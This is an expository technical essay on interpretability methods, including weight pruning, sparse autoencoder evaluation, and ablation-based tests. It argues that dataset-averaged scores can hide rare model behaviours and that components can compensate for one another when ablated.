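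A hypothetical weight might matter on only one token in a million, where it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.9. Removing the weight would raise the loss on that token by log(0.9/0.5), or 0.588 nats. Its helpfulness is a millionth of that, about 0.0000006 nats, which is roughly 40 times an even share of the loss budget.

This weight would be active about 1,000 times in a billion tokens. If it had no other effects, its confidence interval would run from about 550 to 620 billionths of a nat. With *ε* set at an even share, the test would class the weight as helpful. With *ε* set at a millionth of the budget, about 4,900 billionths, the test would class it as practically zero, even though it turns an even chance into a confident prediction when it is active. About 17,000 weights like this would together account for a loss increase of 0.01 nats if their effects added up.

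Removing the least effective 70% of weights would not delete a strong but rarely used weight, because effectiveness depends on the square of a weight's strength. The hypothetical weight adds about 2.2 to the logit of the correct token, which gives it an effectiveness of about 217 billionths, some 1,700 times the cut-off of 0.13 billionths. A weight this strong would fall below the cut-off only if it were used less than once in 1.7 billion tokens. The model trained on only 98 million tokens, so it would probably have had no chance to learn such a connection.

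The result changes if the increase of 2.2 comes from many weights. Suppose 42 weights, perhaps from different features and earlier tokens, contribute equally to it. Each weight then has 1/1,764 of the original effectiveness, just below the cut-off, so the pruning would remove all 42. The probability of the correct token would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, but the average loss would rise by only 0.0000006 nats. Removing 17,000 such groups would raise the average loss by about 0.01 nats. Together, the groups would contain about 714,000 weights, or 0.3% of those the pruning removed.

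Helpfulness scores would also understate the damage. Removing one of the 42 weights raises the loss on the relevant token by about 0.0054 nats, because the other 41 keep the probability close to 0.9. The 42 separate increases add up to 0.22 nats, but removing the whole group raises the loss by 0.59. Averaged over all text, each weight's helpfulness would be about 5 billionths of a nat, a third of an even share.

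Turner and colleagues acknowledge that removing several weights together can have such nonlinear effects. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete account of *n* components would require testing every combination of them, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. This is impractical even for a few dozen components.

### Connections that seem unused

The model in these experiments is tiny, but Turner and colleagues mention similar signs of interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model. Many of its virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues had earlier suggested that these were interference weights, but without further evidence.

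Some of these connections may be used only rarely. If a connection is never used in 10 million tokens, its true frequency is probably below about one in 3 million, and many rare behaviours could occur less often than that. A strong negative weight can also keep two features from ever being active together, in which case the connection has an effect even though it looks unused.

About 15.9 million of the one-layer model's virtual weights, or 4.8%, had an effectiveness of exactly zero on the 537 million tokens. That sample was more than five times as large as the model's training set, so these weights are unlikely to support anything the model learned from a reasonable number of examples. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens can learn from much rarer events, many of which a sample of 537 million tokens would miss.

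Small models may also have fewer rare behaviours to lose. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed simple networks that learn a mixture of tasks. The networks retained features in order of their utility, which is

*u* = task frequency × feature strength

A narrow network therefore fills its space with features of common tasks. If it briefly learns a rare task, further training on common tasks overwrites what it learned. Huang and colleagues then added new tasks to the training data of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Pruning had little effect on a model with 2.9 million parameters, but that model is smaller than any of these, and pruning may do more harm to models that have learned more uncommon behaviours.

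Turner and colleagues average both of their scores over text and judge the pruned model by its average loss. They do not test which rare behaviours depended on the removed weights. A direct test would be to compare the full and pruned models' loss on each token and examine the tokens where loss rose most. Repeating this with groups of weights that affect the same prediction would help find cases like the 42 weights above.

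It is also unclear whether researchers can safely ignore connections that really are interference. Olah and colleagues think they probably can when checking a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended), but they are not fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that interference contributes to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has little effect on ordinary text partly because other paths lower the same logit. On an unusual input where those paths were inactive, the weight would affect the output more.

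## What sparse autoencoders leave out

Turner and colleagues could score every connection because their model was tiny. Researchers often divide larger models into interpretable parts using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate a model's internal activations as a sum of learned features. They commonly judge an SAE by how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's approximation replaces the original activations. This measure is also an average over a dataset, so it can stay high even when the SAE has no features for rare concepts.

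### Training and testing an SAE

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The encoder takes the activations at one position in a text, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and calculates how strongly each of a large number of features is present. The decoder gives every feature a direction and adds these directions up in proportion to the features' strengths. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs in this way on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in March 2024. If *x* is the list of activations, the strength of feature *i* is

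*fᵢ*(*x*) = max(0, *eᵢ*·*x* + *cᵢ*)

and the reconstruction is

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

Training adjusts the encoder's settings *eᵢ* and *cᵢ*, the directions *dᵢ* and the constant *b* to minimise

mean of [ ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)‖*dᵢ*‖ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on feature strength, which keeps most features at zero on any one token. *λ* sets the balance between the two. The largest of these SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on the average token. Its reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

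*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the penalty with a fixed limit. Its SAEs keep only the *k* strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero.

Researchers test an SAE by running the language model up to the chosen layer, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and running the later layers on the result. This in effect ablates everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The rise in the model's loss measures how much the replacement worsens the model's predictions.

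### Loss recovered

Researchers often report this cost as a percentage called loss recovered. It compares the rise in loss with the rise they get by setting the same activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats, and it rises to 3 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations and to 13 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 1 − 1/11, or 91%, of the loss that zeroing adds, but the model's perplexity has still risen from 7.4 to 20.1, which is a severe drop in ability.

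The score is high because the baseline is so poor. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model discards everything the earlier layers computed. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so a loss of 13 is worse than guessing uniformly. If another baseline, such as mean ablation, gave a loss of 7 nats instead, the same SAE would recover only 80%. As with other ablation scores, papers should report the baseline, and for this score they should also report the original loss.

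### The gap as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues made the same objection to zero ablation and proposed a different comparison: how much compute it would take to train a language model from scratch to the loss that the original model has with the SAE inserted. For GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE, it would take only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, even though the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation.

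The same half-nat rise in loss represents a much greater drop in ability in a better model, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 nats is equivalent to training with 12% of the original compute, while a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is equivalent to training with 0.3%.

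To convert loss to compute, researchers have to estimate precisely how loss depends on compute, using a series of smaller models trained in the same way as the original. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2 nats, a scaling exponent of −0.05 gives 15% of the original compute, while −0.06 gives 20%.

The result also depends on the SAE's position in the network. Replacing one attention layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction usually raises the loss very little, because the residual stream carries most of the information past that layer. Replacing an MLP block's output raises the loss more, and replacing the residual stream raises it most. An equivalent compute of 50% at an attention layer could therefore reflect a worse reconstruction than 50% in the residual stream. Raw loss has the same problem. Researchers could correct for it by comparing the result with the equivalent compute after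 ablating the same site, but they would again have to choose a baseline.

An SAE can also be useful despite a large gap. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents a certain concept needs only a good feature for that concept. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every possible set of activations, which would explain nothing. The gap is therefore a weak objection to findings about a particular feature, but a strong one to any claim that an SAE's features account for most of what the model does.

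### How many skills a small gap could hide

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, provide a way to estimate how much ability a small rise in loss might represent. They suppose that a language model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used skills first. The frequency of the *k*th skill follows a power law,

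*pₖ* = *k*^−(*α*+1) / *ζ*(*α*+1)

where *ζ*(*α*+1) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Each prediction depends on at most one skill. If the average loss is *b* on tokens whose skill the model lacks and *a* on tokens whose skill it has, a model with the first *n* skills has a loss of about

*L*(*n*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) *n*^−*α* / (*α* *ζ*(*α*+1))

The part of the loss above *a* therefore shrinks as *n*^−*α*, so it shrinks very slowly when *α* is small. Michaud and colleagues measured how loss falls with the number of parameters across six Pythia models and found an exponent of about 0.083. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, that exponent equals *α*. In a model with a million skills, the less common half would then matter on only about 1.8% of tokens.

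Suppose that an SAE perfectly preserves the most common skills and loses all the others. The table shows the model's results for an original loss of 2 nats, a loss of 13 nats when zeros replace the activations, and *a* = 0. The compute column uses the exponent of −0.05 from the earlier illustration.

| Loss with SAE (nats) | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute | Skills kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 61% | 74% |
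| 2.2 | 98.2% | 15% | 32% |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Under these assumptions, an SAE that recovers 98.2% of the loss keeps only about a third of the model's skills. If 1 nat of the original loss were unavoidable (*a* = 1), it would keep only 11%.

These percentages show what is possible and are not estimates for any real SAE. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism with networks trained on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on several skills. Removing one skill might then do little damage while the others remain, and the simple sum over skills would no longer be accurate.

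The quantization model's predictions about training are also uncertain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares it with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The quantization model predicts that loss falls faster with the number of parameters than with the number of training steps. The Domino model predicts equal rates, which seems closer to published results. Both models fail if skill frequencies are exactly inversely proportional to rank, because they then predict that larger networks do no better than smaller ones.

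Applying the model to SAEs also requires assuming that the whole rise in loss comes from missing skills. Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing applies here too, since a faulty reconstruction can also feed false information to later layers. In that case, fewer skills are missing than we would estimate from the loss.

### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues looked directly for missing concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to that concept.

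The model could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest SAE the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was similar across the categories and lower in larger SAEs.

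The threshold was always slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" features, those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million alive features, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, an SAE would need around a billion alive features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

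The definition of "alive" can exclude useful rare features. A feature that is active on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never being active in 10 million tokens, so some of the features that Templeton and colleagues counted as dead may have represented real concepts. This is unlikely to explain most of the dead features, which made up 65% of the largest SAE. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in an SAE of 16 million features by changing the training method.

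Training data is another limit. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of text needed grows in proportion to the number of features. An SAE that needed 1,000 examples would have to process a trillion tokens to learn a concept that appears once per billion tokens. Gao and colleagues found slower growth on GPT-4, where the tokens needed rose roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. They expect this trend to break down eventually, because each feature would otherwise receive less and less data.

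Templeton and colleagues caution that their SAEs' training text was very similar to Claude's own, so their results can't show whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data or in the SAE's to get its own feature. They also note that a concept without its own feature may be represented by a combination of others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search for one feature per concept will then miss the concept even though the reconstruction contains it.

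### When extra features go to common concepts

Some of the extra features in a larger SAE subdivide concepts that a smaller one already covers. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower features in the largest. Other features in the larger SAEs were new, such as a group about earthquakes. An SAE therefore covers fewer separate concepts than it has features.

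Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed this division of features mathematically. They treat an SAE's training as a problem of allocation. If concept *i* appears with frequency *pᵢ*, and the SAE's loss on it is *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) when *nᵢ* features represent it, training minimises

Σ *pᵢLᵢ*(*nᵢ*), with Σ *nᵢ* = *N*

where *N* is the total number of features. In the simplest case, a concept is either present or absent, and one feature represents it completely. The best SAE then gives one feature to each of the *N* most common concepts and none to the rest. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues observed.

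Other concepts may vary continuously. If a concept's activations lie on a circle, an SAE can use dozens of features that each cover a short arc, and every extra feature slightly improves the reconstruction. Suppose such a concept appears on 10% of tokens and another feature would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001, for an average gain of 0.0001. A first feature for a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 might lower the loss on that token by 0.9, for an average gain of 0.000009. Training would favour the extra arc feature because its average gain is about 11 times larger, although a researcher would probably learn more from a feature for the rare concept.

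The outcome depends on two rates. If concept frequencies fall as *i*^−(1+*α*) and the loss on each concept falls as *nᵢ*^−*β*, the SAE runs into trouble when *β* is smaller than *α*. The number of concepts it discovers then grows only as

*N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*))

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, ten times as many features would cover only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common concept of this continuous kind took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. As the SAE grew, its loss would keep falling, but a shrinking share of its features would represent new concepts.

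Nobody has measured *α* or *β* for a real model's concepts, so it is unknown whether real SAEs behave like this. In the researchers' experiments, the problem disappeared when the artificial activations varied in strength as well as direction. The SAEs then soon stopped benefiting from extra features, which would leave more features for rare concepts.

### What remains in the error

Researchers call the part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. If the error consists only of features that the SAE has not learned yet, a large enough SAE should remove it.

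They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activations, and split the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, among SAEs with about the same number of active features, the linear part was smaller in wider SAEs, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. Unlearned features should therefore mostly be in the linear part.

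A second experiment supports this view. Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose error had linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These differences are small, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features.

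The nonlinear part also affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model regained a share of its lost performance roughly proportional to that part's size. If the nonlinear part does stay constant as SAEs get wider, widening them won't fully close the gap in loss. A better method of choosing feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

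Larger SAEs also tended to have their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Some contexts therefore remain hard to reconstruct even with many more features, but this does not show that rare concepts are the cause. The study used about 247,000 tokens of general text, too few to contain most rare concepts. Its findings describe the error on fairly ordinary text, where missing rare features would contribute very little.

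### Training data and the refusal direction

How often a concept appears depends on the text, so the choice of training text can determine whether an SAE represents it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using a small chatbot, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 features, the same settings and 400 million tokens of training text.

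| SAE trained on | Tested on | Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 0.390 | 96.18 |
| The Pile | Conversations | 0.502 | 95.07 |
| Conversations | The Pile | 0.616 | 93.66 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 0.280 | 97.11 |

On conversations, the SAEs differ by only about one percentage point in loss recovered, even though the SAE trained on the Pile raises the loss 29% more. The difference in loss recovered is small because the metric divides each SAE's rise in loss by the rise from replacing the activations with zeros, which is about 10 nats.

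Kissane and colleagues then tested how well each SAE represented refusal. Earlier research had linked chatbots' refusal of harmful requests to one direction in their activations. To find this direction, the researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the difference between the model's activations at the end of each. They repeated the calculation with each SAE's reconstructed activations and compared the results with the original direction.

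The SAE trained on conversations reproduced the direction much more accurately than the one trained on the Pile. One of its features approximated the direction better than the best combination of 32 features from the Pile SAE. The most important features in the conversation SAE responded to the end of harmful or harmless requests, while some of those in the Pile SAE responded to line breaks or to the end of the chatbot's answers.

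Kissane and colleagues suggest that an SAE with limited features learns only the broad concept of harm from the Pile, because harmful instructions are rare there and general text about harm is more common. The training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on conversations and Qwen's base model, the version before chatbot training, captured the chatbot's refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile and the chatbot itself.

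Loss recovered on conversations was only slightly higher for the SAE that was better for studying refusal, and on the Pile it was higher for the other SAE. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset for each version of one small model, so the size of the difference could vary elsewhere.

### Specialized SAEs

If the concepts of interest belong to a known subject, researchers can make them more common in the training text instead of building a far larger SAE. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed this approach in *Decoding Dark Matter* and called the results Specialized SAEs. They start with an SAE trained on general text and continue training it on text about one subject. To find that text, they use a small relevant sample to guide an automated search of a large general collection.

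The study compared several search methods, using a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens in OpenWebText. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the seed. Dense retrieval represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and selects the documents whose numbers are closest to the seed's, so it can find relevant text that uses different words. A third method reranks the results by how similarly the seed and each document would change the SAE's weights during training.

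All of these methods beat further training on the full OpenWebText collection when tested on text from physics papers. Keyword search did much worse on physics questions and instructions, while dense retrieval's performance dropped less. Reranking improved on dense retrieval only slightly. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the questions and instructions, a sign that the SAE was fitting the papers' format.

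Muhamed and colleagues also counted the different tokens that the features promote, where each feature promotes the ten tokens whose logits it raises most. The SAE trained with dense retrieval covered a larger share of rare physics tokens than the one trained on general text. This is evidence of better coverage, but a feature can promote a token without detecting the concept behind it.

### Giving more weight to large errors

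Even within one subject, the average error gives rare concepts little influence. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs with a tilted loss. If *Lᵢ* is the SAE's loss on data point *i* in a batch of *N*, and *t* is the tilt, the loss is

*L̃*(*t*) = (1/*t*) log [ (1/*N*) Σ *e*^(*tLᵢ*) ]

As *t* approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. During training, each data point has a weight proportional to *e*^(*tLᵢ*), so points with large losses affect the SAE more.

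Suppose 99 of 100 data points have a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 5. The average loss is 1.04, and the high-loss point has 1% of the weight. With *t* = 1, the tilted loss is 1.43 and that point has 36% of the weight. With *t* = 5, the tilted loss is 4.08 and that point has nearly all the weight.

The formula doesn't measure rarity. It gives extra weight to a rare concept only if the concept appears in the batch and the SAE reconstructs it badly. It gives the same extra weight to common text that the SAE reconstructs badly, including text with reconstruction errors that Engels and colleagues suspect an SAE can't remove.

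Muhamed and colleagues first tested the tilted loss on a very small language model trained on children's stories, using SAEs with 64 features. Tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. The features also pointed in a wider range of directions. When they used the tilted loss to specialise an existing SAE for physics, its features covered more of the rare tokens, and a stronger tilt increased this coverage further.

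The tilted loss made some features broader, so they detected more examples but allowed less precise control over individual concepts. It also takes more computation than an ordinary average, and a high tilt can make training slow or numerically unstable. Specialized SAEs trained with the tilted loss had similar perplexity on physics text to those trained with the ordinary loss, except when the number of active features was unusually high or low.

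Specialisation can also make an SAE worse on other text. In Kissane and colleagues' results, an SAE trained on conversations raised loss on the Pile by 0.616 nats, more than twice as much as one trained on the Pile. The conversation SAE had never trained on the Pile, though, so this is only a rough guide to Specialized SAEs, which start from an SAE trained on general text and might retain more of what it learned.

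### Removing an unwanted signal

In a practical task, Muhamed and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. They then ablated the SAE features most responsible for its use of gender and tested it on a balanced set. The "worst group" is the one the classifier got right least often out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

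| SAE | Accuracy overall (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No features ablated | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| General | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Specialized | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| General, one-eighth of the features | 80.5 | 48.6 |
| Specialized, one-eighth of the features | 89.6 | 78.8 |

Specialisation raised overall accuracy by only 1.7 points but worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points. The researchers needed only five biographies as a seed to find the 8 million tokens used for the extra training. Most of the advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the features. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.5% with the Specialized SAE and 89.0% with the general one. The experiment supports the value of relevant training data, but it does not test the detection of rare concepts because gender is common in ordinary text.

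### Better fit and better detection

An SAE with lower reconstruction error is often better at isolating a concept in one feature, but not always. Gao and colleagues tested SAEs on GPT-2 small with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they found the single feature that best predicted the answer. SAEs with more features generally did better. Allowing more features to be active at once makes reconstruction easier, but it improved the results only up to a point and then made them worse.

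*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies ways an SAE can miss a concept because of the concept's geometry, regardless of its frequency. A standard SAE feature is active on one side of a flat boundary through the space of activations, so it can't isolate a concept that needs a curved boundary. An SAE that always keeps the *k* strongest features has difficulty when some concepts need more features than others. The paper demonstrates both failures on artificial data, and reports similar limitations in an image model and in small language models trained on artificial languages. It argues that plots of reconstruction error against sparsity are not enough to compare how well SAEs extract concepts, and proposes a design, SpaDE, that handles both cases better. A rare concept whose geometry doesn't suit the SAE could therefore remain undetected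 even if researchers made it common in the training text.

A concept can also be easy to find in the activations even if no SAE feature captures it well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well SAE features from Gemma 2 models detect whether a question is answerable. They found that probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the residual stream, can outperform SAE features. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find concepts someone has already thought to look for.

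None of these three studies sorts its concepts by frequency. A direct test would measure how well several SAEs with different values of loss recovered detect the same concepts, grouped from common to rare. It would need to test combinations of features as well as single ones, because a concept like New York City may be present in the reconstruction even if no single feature represents it.

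## Testing importance input by input

Pruning scores, curvature estimates and SAE losses all average over a dataset, so effects that occur on only a few inputs contribute little to them. A researcher can instead ablate a component on one input and see whether the output changes. But this test can miss a component that the network normally uses on that input, because other components may compensate after the ablation.

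### When other components compensate

Suppose components A and B each output 1 when the opening of a memorised phrase appears. A later layer adds 6 × min(1, A + B) to the logit of the phrase's next token. Either component is enough to produce the full 6, so removing one changes nothing. Removing both lowers the token's probability from 0.90 to 0.02 and raises the loss by 3.7 nats. A researcher who deleted every component with a conditional effect of zero would delete both and lose the behaviour.

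The opposite error is also possible. If component C adds 4 to the correct token's logit and component D subtracts 4, removing both leaves that logit unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it.

| Removed | Probability with A and B | Probability with C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First only | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Second only | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.90 |

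Researchers call compensation of the first kind self-repair. They measure it by comparing a component's direct effect, which is the amount the component itself adds to the correct token's logit, with how much that logit falls when they remove the component. If an attention head adds 2 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have restored the other 1.5. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged it to develop backup components.

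Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general text in several families of models. Later components usually restored only part of the head's direct effect, but the amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. The final normalisation step accounted for some of this repair, restoring up to about 30% of the direct effect. The measured effect of ablating one component therefore combines its own contribution with a repair that varies between inputs.

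Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but this is feasible only for a small number of components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 influential attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five other models of the same design. They replaced the heads' activations with those from another prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. In GPT-2 small, replacing a single head or a pair of heads was never enough to change the answer in this way, while replacing one pair was enough in each of the other models.

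### Searching for the most damaging combination

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) proposes adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), a method that divides a model's weights into parts and predicts which parts the model needs at each token. Removing any combination of the other parts, fully or partly, should then leave the output nearly the same. VPD searches for combinations whose removal damages the output instead of testing every one.

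By this standard, C and D are both needed, because removing either one alone changes the output. Only one of A and B is needed, because either can be removed if the other is kept. A VPD explanation can therefore leave out a spare mechanism, in which case deleting only the detector it includes would not remove the behaviour.

The method begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Bushnaq and colleagues define them by

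*W* = Σ *u*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ + Δ

Each part has rank one, so it reads a single direction *v*ₖ in its input and writes to a single direction *u*ₖ in its output. For an input *x*, it adds (*v*ₖ·*x*)*u*ₖ. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

A second network then looks at the model's internal activations and gives every part a causal importance *g*ₖ between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means that the part can go, and a value of 1 means that it must stay. Training penalises the average over tokens of

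Σ *g*ₖᵖ

where *p* is a positive constant, so the network has an incentive to mark few parts as needed. Another penalty rises slightly faster than the frequency with which a part is needed. It makes one part that does two unrelated jobs more expensive than two parts that do one each.

To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each part by a mask *m*ₖ:

*W*′ = Σ *m*ₖ*u*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ, with *g*ₖ ≤ *m*ₖ ≤ 1

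A mask of 1 leaves a part intact, and a mask of 0 removes it. Parts with an importance of 1 always have a mask of 1, while parts with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. VPD runs the model with the masked weights and measures the KL divergence between its output and the original model's. It draws some masks at random and finds others by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to increase the divergence. Training then changes the parts and their predicted importance to reduce the divergence.

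This requirement rules out explanations that merely memorise the data. Someone could invent a separate part for every training text, choose each one to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark all the others as unneeded. This lookup table would pass a test that removed every unneeded part. It fails when the masks switch some of the other texts' parts back on, because those parts disrupt the output.

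VPD's predecessor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), used only random masks. These catch simple errors but can miss damage that requires a particular combination of masks. In the example of A and B, suppose that neither detector is marked as needed. The behaviour suffers whenever their masks add up to less than 1, which happens in half of all uniform random draws. With ten such detectors, only 1 draw in 3.6 million gives a total below 1. A gradient search can find the combination much sooner if partial removal has some effect. If the output doesn't change until most of the detectors are removed, the gradient is zero up to that point and the search may fail too.

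### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations to logits. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, each with an average importance above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

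The table shows the loss on held-out text without the remainder Δ. The last column gives the share of its training run that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss (nats) | Share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9 |
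| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Random masks did less damage than removing all the unneeded parts, because they leave those parts at half strength on average. Random ablation is therefore a fairly lenient test, but it still raised the loss by 0.13 nats, which is equivalent to losing nearly three-quarters of the training run.

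The decomposition withstood adversarial ablation only when the search was short. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Uniform guessing would give a lower divergence than the last two values. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts are therefore essential to the model's output, or can at least severely disrupt it.

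The difference between random and adversarial ablation is clearest on single prompts. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched in two ways for the parts behind this prediction. One search only required the prediction to hold when the other parts were removed, and it found six parts. The other also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks, and it kept 150.

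| Parts kept | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Others chosen adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry forward to the next word the information that "princess" is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" by making pronouns more likely. On their own, the six parts give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, partly because they leave out pathways that favour other words. This simple explanation would have passed a test with random ablation, but it fails under adversarial ablation. Even the set of 150 parts is incomplete, since the worst combination of the remaining parts still lowers the probability of "her" below its original value.

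Removing everything outside a small set of components can also make an important one look unnecessary. On the prompt "< u , v", the original model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the output parts of the second attention layer (layer 1 in the paper) at that position lowers this to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same parts from a circuit of 158 parts, with everything else already removed, the probability stayed at about 1. When they put adversarial masks on everything else instead, removing those parts lowered the probability to 0.021, much closer to the result in the full model.

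The bracket prompt gives a real example of single and joint removal. Removing one part from a late layer lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The loss rises by 1.24 and 0.81 nats for the separate removals, a total of 2.05, and by 2.48 for the joint removal. Almost all of the excess comes from the way logits become probabilities. On the log-odds scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the separate removals cause reductions of 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19 before rounding, and the joint removal causes a reduction of 3.22. A joint loss above the sum of the separate losses is therefore not enough to establish self-repair, in which components compensate for each other.

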